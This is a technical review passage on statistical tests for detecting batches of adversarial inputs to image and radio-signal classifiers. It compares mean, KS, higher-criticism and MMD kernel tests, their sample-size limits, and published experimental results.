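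Shihab and colleagues also prove that no score has an efficacy above χ, so χ in the example must be at least 1.25. If it is exactly 1.25, the inequality implies that no test can reach 80% power on 1,000 images when the contamination rate is below 2.7%. A sharper calculation for large batches puts the lowest detectable rate at 2.486/(χ√m), or 6.3%. The mean test already reaches that rate, because r changes linearly with confidence in this case. If χ were 3, the best test would detect a rate of about 2.6%, while the mean test would still need 6.3%. However, the defender would have to know r, and therefore the attack, to build the best test.

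The limit is specific to the scores the test uses. Confidence scores omit much of what a network computes about an image, so χ can be larger for the network's internal features or for the image itself.

### Scores that clean images almost never produce

The limit is weak when χ is very large, and it disappears when χ is infinite. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) covers attacks ("signals" in the paper) that sometimes produce values that clean data never do. If a fixed share of the adversarial scores are such values, detection becomes reliable once π is well above 1/m, rather than 1/√m, because the defender can flag any batch that contains even one of them.

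In practice, adversarial images are unlikely to have scores that are impossible for clean images, but scores that are rare for clean images have a similar effect. Suppose that in the invented example, one clean image in 10,000 has a confidence below 0.4, compared with one adversarial image in ten. The defender counts the images below 0.4.

- In a clean batch of 1,000, the expected count is 0.1, and two or more occur in only about 0.5% of batches. A test that flags two or more has 80% power at π = 2.9%.
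- In a clean batch of 10,000, the expected count is 1, and four or more occur in about 2% of batches. A test that flags four or more has 80% power at π = 0.45%.

The mean test needs a contaminated share of 6.3%, or 2% in a batch ten times as large. Its limit therefore falls by a factor of only about 3.2, while the limit for the count falls by a factor of more than six. These images have almost no effect on the KS test. At π = 2.9%, the gap at a confidence of 0.4 is only 0.003, and the threshold for 1,000 images is 0.043.

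The defender usually won't know that 0.4 is the right cut-off, so higher criticism uses many cut-offs and keeps the strongest result. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the idea to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 hypothesis tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone. Tukey proposed dividing the difference between the two numbers by its standard deviation. Donoho and Jin do this for every significance level in a range.

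For confidence scores, each image's percentile among clean scores plays the part of a p-value. If S(t) is the share of the batch with a percentile of t or less, the statistic is

HC = the largest, over t, of √m (S(t) − t) / √( t(1 − t) ).

The KS statistic uses the same differences but does not divide them by their standard deviation. The standard deviation at t = 0.0001 is a fiftieth of its value at t = 0.5, so higher criticism can detect a difference that is negligible for the KS test. If five images in 1,000 have percentiles at or below 0.0001, S(t) − t is 0.0049, but the standardized value is 15.5. As written, the higher criticism statistic measures an excess of low scores. Cai and Wu's version also covers attacks that raise confidence, because it takes the absolute difference and searches both ends of the range of t.

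#### How far tail-sensitive tests can go

Donoho and Jin worked out the limits for normal measurements with a standard deviation of 1. A share π = m^(−b) of them has its mean raised by √(2r ln m), where r now measures the strength of the shift. They take b between ½ and 1, so that the altered share is smaller than 1/√m. As m grows, reliable detection is possible if r exceeds

- b − ½, for b up to ¾;
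- (1 − √(1 − b))², for b above ¾.

Higher criticism succeeds above this boundary without using b or r, and every test fails below it. If 10 of 10,000 measurements are altered, b is ¾ and the boundary is at r = ¼, a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations.

Simpler tests work over less of this range. A test on the most extreme value matches higher criticism only when b is at least ¾. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails for every b above ½ because the many clean values outweigh the few altered ones.

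The best cut-off for detecting altered values lies above their mean. If they are shifted by two standard deviations, half of them lie above 2, but so do 2.3% of the clean values. Only 16% of the altered values lie above 3, but just 0.13% of the clean ones do, so the altered values stand out more there. Donoho and Jin show that for weak shifts in very large samples, the best cut-off is twice the shift.

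A difference in spread alone can make altered values detectable. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) calls its effect on detectability surprising. For normal data, χ is infinite if the altered values have the same mean and at least twice the variance. With five times the variance, they are detectable down to rates of order m^(−0.8), according to Cai and Wu's formula. The mean test would have no useful power against such a change.

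These results are for very large samples, and even ten billion measurements may not be enough. In one of Donoho and Jin's calculations, with π = 1/√m and r = 0.05, the expected signal at that sample size is 2.29, below the 2.50 typical of the statistic on clean data. They leave open whether the theory describes small samples well. The smallest p-value can also make the statistic very large by chance, so they suggest a version that ignores p-values below 1/m. *Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2015) cites numerical work by Walther in which other tests that adapt to an unknown signal had much higher power than higher criticism at the same sample size.

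Higher criticism also requires the defender to know the clean distribution accurately in the extreme tail. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that Donoho and Jin assume this distribution is known. A reference set of 1,000 images is too small to show whether a score is a one-in-1,000 or a one-in-10,000 event, and the whole advantage in the invented example depends on that difference. Using all the class probabilities instead of only the highest might supply more evidence, but *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) says it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give optimal tests for multivariate data.

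Even if confidence separates adversarial from clean images perfectly, there is a limit to how small a contaminated share π a test can reliably detect. A batch of m images from a contaminated source contains no adversarial images with probability (1 − π)^m, and it then looks exactly like a clean batch. A test with α = 0.05 flags such a batch at most 5% of the time. Reaching 80% power therefore requires π to be at least about 1.6/m, which is 0.16% for 1,000 images.

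### The rate and the separation

All these limits depend on the attack as well as on π. Shihab and colleagues note that no useful guarantee can be based only on the contamination rate and the sample size, because an attack might leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

The same dependence makes it hard to estimate the contaminated share from an alarm. In the example, the batch mean falls by 0.0075 if 5% of the images are adversarial and their mean confidence is 0.15 below the clean mean. It falls by the same amount if the share is 10% and the difference is 0.075, or if the share is 1% and the difference is 0.75.

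The full distribution of confidences can't determine the rate either without assumptions about A, but it gives a lower limit. The gap between two cumulative distributions is never more than 1, so πΔ is at most π. If the clean distribution is known, π is therefore at least D − θ with confidence 1 − α. For example, if D is 0.10 in a batch of 1,000 images, the defender can be 95% confident that at least 5.7% of the source is adversarial, whatever the attack.

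The rate can be estimated more directly with a sample of adversarial scores from the same attack. Shihab and colleagues divide the observed shift in means by the shift between the clean and contaminated samples. They first reduce the numerator and enlarge the denominator to allow for sampling error, which gives a valid lower limit on the rate. The method needs a lot of data. With 1,000 images in each of the three samples, the limit in the invented example would typically not rise above zero until the true rate passed 65%. In their own experiments with 512 items, the limit never rose above zero. They calculate that certifying a rate of 10% to 20% would have required between about 3,500 and 79,000 items per group.

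### Testing against a tolerated rate

An operator may tolerate a few adversarial images and want an alarm only when their share π exceeds some rate π₀. The null hypothesis is then π ≤ π₀ instead of π = 0. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of this hypothesis for organizations that buy training data from others.

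Such a hypothesis requires π to be defined so that the data can determine its value. Vejling and colleagues assume that A is a "proper novelty" distribution, meaning that no part of it is a copy of P. If the confidence scores of half of an attack's images followed exactly the clean distribution, that half would count as clean, so π can be lower than the actual share of adversarial images.

The tests begin by ranking each suspect image against the reference set. If low scores are suspicious, an image's conformal p-value is

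(1 + the number of reference scores at or below its own) / (n + 1).

A clean image's p-value is equally likely to take any of its possible values. One of the tests, named after the statistician John Storey, counts the images whose p-values are above a cut-off λ. If the count is too low, this indicates that the batch has too few clean images. To be safe, the test assumes that none of the tolerated adversarial images has a p-value above λ.

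Suppose that λ is 1/8, the batch has 1,000 images and the reference set is very large. A clean batch should have about 875 images above the cut-off. If the operator tolerates 5% contamination, the expected number could be as low as 95% of that, or about 831. Allowing for chance, the test rejects the hypothesis at α = 0.05 if the count is 811 or less.

This tolerance raises the smallest detectable share considerably when adversarial and clean scores overlap. In the invented example, suppose the largest gap, 0.4, occurs at this cut-off. Each percentage point of contamination then removes only about four images from the count. With no tolerance, the test reaches 80% power at a contamination rate of about 7%. With a tolerance of 5%, the same power requires about 18%, and even an unlimited batch could not lead to rejection below 11%, because the test must allow for the possibility that a few very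 distinctive images caused the whole shift.

Vejling and colleagues offer four tests:

- The Storey test and a similar one based on a quantile of the p-values control false alarms for any sample size.
- The Fisher test, which adds logarithms of the p-values, and the Sum test, which adds the p-values themselves, do so only as the reference set becomes large.

The simulations mixed retinal photographs from two collections and tested ten data suppliers at a time, with 40 images from each supplier and 40 for calibration. The suppliers' contamination rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The Storey test identified 91% of the suppliers above the tolerated rate when that rate was zero, 81% when it was 10%, and 70% when it was 20%. The Fisher test identified 89%, 76% and 61%. In a separate simulation with half the suppliers exactly at the tolerated rate, the average share of rejections that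 were wrong was at most 11.2%, against a target of 10%. Many of the suppliers in the first simulation were heavily contaminated, so the high detection rates are weak evidence of how well the tests detect batches just above the tolerated rate.

Failing to reject π ≤ π₀ does not show that the contamination rate is below π₀. Shihab and colleagues argue that such a result means little unless the test's power is also reported. If a batch of 1,000 images raises no alarm, the defender in the example could report that the mean test would have caught this attack 80% of the time at a contamination rate of 6.3%. For an attack that lowers mean confidence by only 0.05, the rate would have to be 19% for the test to have the same power. If an attacker reduced the difference to less than about 0.01, the test would fall short of 80% power even if every image were adversarial.

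## Softmax tests on adversarial images and radio signals

Sun and Lampert did not try KS(conf) on adversarial examples, but two other early experiments applied tests of the same kind to them. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered images with FGSM, and Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, did the same to radio signals. Both experiments used the whole softmax vector, not only its largest entry.

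### One test per class

A ten-class classifier produces ten probabilities for each input. Rabanser and colleagues run the classifier on the reference set and the suspect batch, then use a two-sample KS test to compare the two sets of outputs one class at a time. The test for "cat", for example, compares the probability of "cat" across all the images in both sets, including those of dogs and trucks.

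If ten independent tests each used α = 0.05, at least one would flag a clean batch about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, K, and flags the batch only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which is 0.005 for ten classes. The probability that at least one of K events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most K × α/K = α. This holds even when the tests are dependent, as they are here because the class probabilities sum to 1, so when one rises, at least one other must fall.

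The correction costs some sensitivity. Replacing α by α/K in the approximate KS threshold gives

θ = √( ln(2K/α) / (2m) ).

For a batch of 1,000 images and α = 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.043 for one test to 0.055 for ten and 0.073 for a thousand. With ten classes, the per-class method is therefore more sensitive than a KS test on confidence only if the gap for some class is roughly 1.3 times the gap in confidence. With a thousand classes, it must be about 1.7 times the gap in confidence.

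Separate tests on each class's probability can also miss an attack that changes which classes have high probabilities at the same time but leaves the distribution of each probability unchanged. A kernel test can in principle detect this change because it compares whole vectors.

### Detection rates on altered images

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. Their classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images with FGSM, drew batches of 10 to 10,000 images and tested each batch at α = 0.05. They repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

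For comparison, they ran a kernel test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The version in the table below used 32 features from an untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights that compresses each image. This was the best representation for the kernel test across all the shifts they tried. The figures are the shares of FGSM batches that each method flagged:

| Images in the batch | KS tests on softmax outputs | Kernel test on autoencoder features |
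|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 3% |
| 20 | 27% | 20% |
| 50 | 40% | 27% |
| 100 | 43% | 27% |
| 200 | 53% | 33% |
| 500 | 77% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 90% | not run |

These rates appear to pool the three fractions, because each is a multiple of 1/30 after rounding, and two image collections, three fractions and five splits give 30 runs. If so, the 83% at 1,000 images means 25 detections and five misses. Even if all five misses occurred at the 10% fraction, the test caught five of the ten batches there. With 30 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs share data and trained networks.

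Results for each fraction are available only as averages over all ten kinds of shift, which also include noise, rotated images and missing classes. With 1,000 images, the softmax method detected 54% of shifts at the 10% fraction, 72% at 50% and 84% at 100%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection might suit the 10% case better. The fractions count every altered image, whether or not it fooled the classifier, so the share of successful adversarial examples may be lower.

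The two methods in the table used different features, so the table doesn't show that KS tests are better than kernel tests in general. In a fairer comparison, where both used the softmax outputs, the KS tests detected 70% of the shifts and the kernel test 50%, across all ten kinds of shift with 1,000 images. The kernel test reached 61% with the autoencoder features. A chi-squared test on the predicted classes alone detected 46%, so the probabilities contain useful evidence that the predicted labels lack.

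The paper does not give the FGSM budget, which makes its adversarial detection rates hard to compare with rates for other attacks. Rabanser and colleagues say they don't offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

### Radio signals

In Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller's scenario, the defender is a jammer. It listens to radio traffic, uses a neural network to identify how each signal encodes its data, and jams signals of one type. The attacker is the transmitter, which alters its signal slightly so that the network misidentifies the encoding but the intended receiver can still decode the message.

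The network distinguished four encodings, or modulations. BPSK, QPSK and 8-PSK use two, four and eight phases of the carrier wave, and 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude. Each synthetic signal consisted of 1,024 complex samples, which the network received as 2,048 real numbers. FGSM with ε = 0.1 reduced the network's accuracy from 99.9% to 48%.

The softmax-based test reduces each signal's four class probabilities to their entropy, the sum of −p log p over the classes. Entropy is zero if one class has probability 1 and largest if all four are equally likely. For each modulation, a two-sample KS test compares the entropies of clean and altered signals. In a similar three-class network, the outputs clustered near certainty for one class before the attack and were widely scattered after it.

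The other test works on the signal itself and doesn't need the network's probabilities. It uses the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR), the highest power in a signal divided by its mean power. Each modulation has a characteristic distribution of this ratio, and small changes to a waveform can disturb it. The table gives p-values for samples of 50 or 200 signals on each side, with every signal on one side altered:

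| Modulation | Entropy, 50 | Entropy, 200 | PAPR, 50 | PAPR, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.00003 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| QPSK | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁸ | 0.0004 | 0.00006 |
| 8-PSK | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 0.00007 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-QAM | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻²² | 0.24 | 0.014 |

At α = 0.05, the entropy test detected the attack on all four modulations with 50 signals. The PAPR test missed the attack on 16-QAM with 50 signals but detected it with 200. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller attribute the miss to the 1,024 samples covering only about 100 transmitted symbols, too few for a stable PAPR when the modulation has many states.

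These tiny p-values come from undiluted samples. Judging from the p-values for 200 signals, the largest gap between the entropy distributions was about 0.96 for BPSK and 0.50 for 16-QAM, while for PAPR it was about 0.32 and 0.16. With dilution, the expected entropy gap would fall to the two-sample threshold of 0.136 when about 14% of the BPSK signals or 27% of the 16-QAM signals were altered. For PAPR, the shares would be about 42% and 88%. Near those shares, the test would have roughly even odds of raising an alarm.

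Each p-value comes from a single random draw, so the experiment gives no detection rates. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller also compared clean signals with other clean signals, and wrongly expected these p-values to approach 1 as the samples grew. When two samples come from the same distribution, the p-value is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 at any sample size. Two of their clean comparisons gave p-values of 0.0044 and 0.02, which would have been false alarms. With sixteen such comparisons, two or more values below 0.05 would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

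The entropy test was much more sensitive than the PAPR test in this simulation, but it may work less well on real transmissions. If the network was trained on clean signals, echoes and interference can change its outputs on non-adversarial signals too. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expect PAPR to be more robust because fading reduces a signal's peak and average power alike, but they leave the effect of transmission on the entropy test to future work.

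### Why confidence can fall or rise

Whether an attack raises or lowers confidence depends partly on how far past the decision boundary the attacker goes, so the scattered radio outputs don't show that attacks generally lower it. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) points out that many early detectors assumed that attacks lower confidence.

Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by K in raw class scores, or logits (K is no longer the number of tests). With C classes, the confidence must lie between

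1 / (1 + (C − 1)e^(−K)) and 1 / (1 + e^(−K)).

The lower limit applies if all the other classes tie with the runner-up, and the upper limit if only the runner-up has any noticeable probability. For ten classes:

| Lead over the runner-up | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.99995 |

At the decision boundary, two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes therefore leaves the confidence near or below 0.5, far lower than on most clean images. If the attacker continues until the new class's logit is 10 higher than any other, the confidence is very close to 1. The Carlini–Wagner attack lets the attacker set the required logit gap.

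Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, tracked 1,000 images through 100 steps of optimisation against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack with a required logit lead of 40, and an iterative version of FGSM. With both attacks, average confidence rose to almost 1 within a few steps, and the largest logit kept rising after that. They call examples optimised beyond this point "over-optimised".

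One of their examples started as a photograph of an arctic fox, which the network recognised with a confidence of 0.99 and a top logit of about 20. The network classified three altered versions as "radio" with a confidence of 1, but their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. An earlier paper on the same problem, *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018), reports that no genuine image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52. That paper set no limit on the size of the perturbations, so an attacker restricted to small ones may not produce such extreme logits.

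A heavily optimised attack can still produce low confidence. The 2018 paper also describes an attack that raises the logits of two classes together. The two classes share nearly all the probability, so confidence stayed near 0.6 even as the examples became better at fooling a second network. A low confidence score can therefore come from either a barely successful attack or a very strong one.

A classifier's confidence under attack also depends on how it was trained. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks, which are trained on attacked images, with conventionally trained counterparts. On CIFAR-10 images altered with PGD, the conventional networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the adversarially trained networks were less overconfident. Under Squares, an attack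 that makes random changes until the label flips, the adversarially trained networks' average confidence barely changed, while the conventional networks' average confidence fluctuated heavily.

### What the direction means for the choice of test

A one-sided mean test misses over-optimised examples, just as it missed the bobcat images. A two-sided test can detect them but is less sensitive to them than to examples at the boundary, because confidence can rise much less than it can fall. In the earlier invented example, clean confidence has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Boundary examples with a confidence of 0.5 are 0.42 below the mean, while over-optimised examples can be at most 0.08 above it. With 1,000 images, α = 0.05 and a power of 0.8, a two-sided mean test can detect a contamination rate of about 2.6% for the boundary examples and 13% for the over-optimised ones.

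A mixture of the two kinds can defeat the mean test. If 16% of the adversarial examples have a confidence of 0.5 and the other 84% have a confidence of 1, their mean is 0.92, the same as for clean examples. The batch mean then does not change at any contamination rate.

A KS test on confidence can still detect this mixture, but its power depends on the share s of clean scores that are also recorded as 1. Just below 1, the cumulative distributions of clean and over-optimised scores differ by 1 − s. This gap is 0.6 if s is 0.4, but only 0.05 if s is 0.95, as might happen with a very accurate classifier or an interface that rounds its outputs.

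The full softmax vector preserves more information than the winning class's confidence alone. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, that confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the winning class leads by about 17 logits, but the probabilities of the other classes stay above 0 until the lead is close to 90. The KS test uses only the order of values, so it can distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻³⁰ as easily as 0.1 from 0.3. Testing the logits directly avoids the rounding, but many purchased classifiers return only probabilities.

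Ozbulak and colleagues use logits to judge single images. For each class, they set a cut-off several interquartile ranges above the upper quartile of the clean logits, and treat anything higher as adversarial. They report 79% "coverage" for ResNet-50, which means that 79% of the range between zero and the highest adversarial logit lies above the cut-off, not that 79% of attacks are caught. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the cut-off can keep the logits below it.

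Per-class tests also detect attacks that change the predicted classes but not the confidence. Suppose ten classes are equally common, and an attacker makes the model assign every adversarial image to the same class, with confidence distributed as it is for clean images. A test on confidence alone has no useful power. But the probability of the target class is high for all adversarial images and only about a tenth of clean ones, a gap of roughly 0.9. Even with the Bonferroni correction, per-class tests on 1,000 images can detect a contamination rate of about 9% with 80% power. This advantage shrinks if the attacker spreads the wrong predictions over the classes in their usual proportions.

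In a comparison on ImageNet, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022, *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*) altered every image in a batch with a very weak FGSM attack (ε = 0.0001). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a fortieth of one 8-bit step, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the change. The attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.4% to 75.2%, so it caused new mistakes on only about one image in twenty.

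They compared per-class KS tests with a t-test on mean confidence and with their own method, which uses ten cut-offs on an entropy-based confidence score. For each cut-off, the method calculates the minimum share of clean images that should lie above it, then adds up any shortfalls in the new batch. The figures are AUCs for telling altered batches from clean ones:

| Images in the batch | Per-class KS tests | t-test on mean confidence | Shortfall method |
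|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The shortfall method needed the fewest images, but it ignores any surplus above a cut-off. The method's statistic would be zero if an attack only raised confidence, so this result applies only to attacks that lower confidence, as the weak FGSM attack evidently did. The per-class tests don't have this restriction, and they performed about as well with 500 or more images.

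The experiment didn't include a KS test on confidence alone, so it doesn't show how much of the per-class tests' advantage over the t-test comes from using the full vector. The AUCs are rough estimates from 15 random splits, and they don't measure whether any test's false-alarm rate stays within the chosen level.

These experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used classifiers that are small or old by current standards, so the reported detection rates are not estimates for today's models. Grabinski and colleagues' comparison shows that a change in training alone can alter how confidence responds to the same attack.

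## Kernel tests on raw inputs

An attack that does not change the distribution of softmax outputs may still leave traces in the inputs. In 2017, Grosse and colleagues looked for these traces by comparing raw inputs. Their test uses nothing from the classifier, so it works the same way for a neural network, a decision tree or a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a flat boundary. It detected small batches of altered handwritten digits, but the same kind of test later failed on colour photographs.

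### Similarity within and between sets

A KS test compares single numbers, whereas a handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixel values. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compares whole inputs. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²),

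where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs and γ is the kernel width. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and the similarity approaches 0 once the distance is well above γ.

Let x and x′ be independent draws from the clean distribution P, and y and y′ independent draws from the batch distribution Q. Then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y),

where E stands for the average over random draws. The first two terms are the average similarities within the two sets, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are equal and the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only in that case.

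Suppose each input is a single number, the reference inputs are 0 and 0.5, and γ is 1. If the suspect inputs are 1.5 and 2, the average similarity is 0.889 within each set and 0.149 between the sets, so MMD² is 0.889 + 0.889 − 0.298 = 1.48. If the suspect inputs are 0.25 and 0.75, the average within each set stays at 0.889, but the average between the sets rises to 0.847, and MMD² drops to 0.08. The within-set averages include each input's similarity to itself, as in the version Grosse and colleagues used. Sampling error keeps that version slightly above zero even for two clean sets, so the test needs a threshold computed from resampled data.

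The MMD is also the most that a function's average value can differ between the two distributions, if the function comes from a certain class of smooth functions. Gretton and colleagues point out that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is defined the same way, but with a different class of functions.

### Sample sizes for undiluted batches

Grosse and colleagues used three collections of data:

- MNIST, with 60,000 images.
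- DREBIN, with 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They reduced its 545,333 yes-or-no features to 955.
- MicroRNA, with 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer patients. They kept five measurements per sample.

The experiments used four attacks on several kinds of model. Besides FGSM, they included the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which picks the most influential features one at a time and changes only a few. A third attack pushes an input straight across an SVM's decision boundary, and a fourth changes features so that an input takes the wrong branch of a decision tree.

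Each test compared equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs using the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, with the p-value estimated from 10,000 bootstrap rounds and α = 0.05. Detection counted as "confident" at a given sample size only if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected the null hypothesis. This standard is strict, since 200 rejections out of 200 imply a power of at least 98.5% with 95% confidence. On clean data, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, as expected at this α.

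The table gives the number of adversarial inputs that confident detection required:

| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

On MNIST, the attacks that changed the fewest pixels were the hardest to detect. JSMA changed about 16 pixels and the decision-tree attack about one. In sets of 1,000 images, the decision-tree attack left the measured MMD at 0.1, about the same as the 0.105 between clean sets, while FGSM with ε = 0.275 raised it to 0.603.

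The DREBIN results for FGSM and the SVM attack are weaker evidence for the test than those for JSMA and the decision-tree attack. The first two attacks turn yes-or-no features into fractions, which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge are easy to spot. A defender could reject any app whose features are not all 0 or 1, without a statistical test. JSMA and the decision-tree attack changed only about two features per app, and the test still detected them with 50 apps.

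### Testing each class separately

Clean digits vary greatly between classes, and this variation can hide a small perturbation, so Grosse and colleagues also ran the test on one class at a time. They grouped the altered inputs by either their original class or the class the model wrongly assigned, and compared each group with clean inputs of that class. In the best cases, this reduced the number of inputs needed from 100 to 50 for JSMA on MNIST and from 50 to 10 for some DREBIN attacks.

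The paper's text and table contradict each other on whether grouping images by predicted class or by original class works better. According to the text, predicted class works better, and grouping by original class failed completely for the decision-tree attack on MNIST. In the table, the test detects that attack with 50 images per original class but doesn't detect it when images are grouped by predicted class. The text seems more plausible, because a 3 that the model labels as an 8 still looks like a 3 and should stand out among real 8s. The difference matters in practice because a defender knows only the predicted classes.

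The smaller sample sizes are also per class. If an attacker spreads the altered images evenly over ten predicted classes, 50 per class is 500 in total. Running ten tests also requires the Bonferroni correction.

### Diluted batches

These sample sizes all assume that every input in the batch is adversarial. If only a share π is, the MMD between the batch and the clean distribution falls to π times its value for a fully adversarial batch. With m inputs in each set, the sampling error in the MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the smallest detectable share does too, as with the mean test. If the test can detect an attack with 50 inputs per set when the whole batch is adversarial, it would need roughly 5,000 per set when 10% of the batch is adversarial, and 500,000 when 1% is.

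Grosse and colleagues mixed clean and adversarial inputs in varying proportions and counted how often the test accepted the null hypothesis. The test missed more batches as the share of clean inputs grew and as the sample shrank. Batches that combined several attacks were also harder to detect if one was hard to detect on its own, such as the decision-tree attack on MNIST. This weakness was their main reason for developing a second defence, a classifier with an extra output class for adversarial inputs.

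Aliyu, van Engelenburg and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results with the same test in *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest*. They used traffic from a Kia Soul's internal network, which carries messages between components such as the engine and brakes. Their classifier was an intrusion detector made up of decision trees trained jointly on data from several vehicles. It used features of the message timing, such as the mean, skewness and entropy.

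With all traffic classes combined, the test needed 50 samples to detect FGSM with ε = 0.5, and 100 to detect FGSM with ε = 0.36 or the SVM attack. It did not detect JSMA, the decision-tree attack, or FGSM with ε = 0.29. JSMA left the classifier's accuracy at about 97.5%, so missing it did no harm. But the decision-tree attack cut accuracy to 34%, and FGSM with ε = 0.29 cut it to 18%, as low as with ε = 0.36. An attack can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even when its MMD is small.

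Diluting batches with clean samples quickly weakened the test. Detection of the SVM attack began to worsen once just over 10% of the batch was clean, and detection of the strongest FGSM attack became much worse at about 40%. The test therefore needed mostly adversarial batches, as the π² rule predicts for batches that are barely large enough without dilution. A batch that is 40% clean must be about 2.8 times as large as an undiluted one to give the same power, so larger batches would tolerate more dilution.

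### The failure on photographs

Carlini and Wagner (2017) repeated the test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, using their own attack. They first checked that the test accepted two sets of clean images as coming from the same distribution. The test then failed to reject the null hypothesis for a set of 100 images, all of them adversarial. On CIFAR-10, it failed even when the set consisted of adversarial versions of all 10,000 test images.

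Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that recent work had shown their approach to be vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, though they note that these take more computation. Carlini–Wagner is one such attack. The test also failed on CIFAR-10 against other kinds of attack. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) reran the experiment for *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* with six attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. The Gaussian-kernel test again failed to detect the adversarial images, although none of the attacks was designed to evade it.

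Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification, reasoning that MMD is one of the most powerful tests for multidimensional data. Their result is strong evidence against this version of the test but weaker evidence against statistical testing in general, because the power of an MMD test depends heavily on its kernel.

### Why success on MNIST did not carry over

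One reason is the size of the perturbations. Grosse and colleagues set the FGSM limit on MNIST to 0.275, about 70 of the 255 intensity steps in an 8-bit image. A typical limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps, or 0.031.

An idealised example shows how much this matters to a kernel based on pixel distances. Suppose that corresponding pixels in two unrelated clean images typically differ by 0.3, and that γ equals the typical distance between such images. The attack moves every pixel by ε, in directions that are unrelated from one image to the next. The number of pixels then cancels out, and the average similarities are approximately:

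| Budget ε | Two clean images | One clean, one altered | Two altered images | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.275 | 0.368 | 0.159 | 0.069 | 0.12 |
| 8/255 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.360 | 0.00004 |

With the smaller budget, the three similarities are almost equal, so MMD² is close to zero and hard to distinguish from random variation between sets of images. The perturbations can still fool the classifier because it responds strongly to particular patterns of pixels, whereas the kernel gives every pixel the same weight.

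Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation, though. On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.07 raised the measured MMD from 0.105 to 0.281. Yet the test failed on CIFAR-10 even at Gao and colleagues' largest budget, which was slightly higher at 0.078.

MNIST digits sit in the centre of a blank frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero and small changes to them are easier to detect. Carlini and Wagner found that typical adversarial examples have small positive values there while examining a different detector, based on principal component analysis, which worked on MNIST but found no difference on CIFAR-10. They did not check whether the border also explained the MMD results. It probably contributed, since changing pixels that almost never vary in clean images increases the distance from all of them, whereas photographs have no such blank region.

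#### Kernel width

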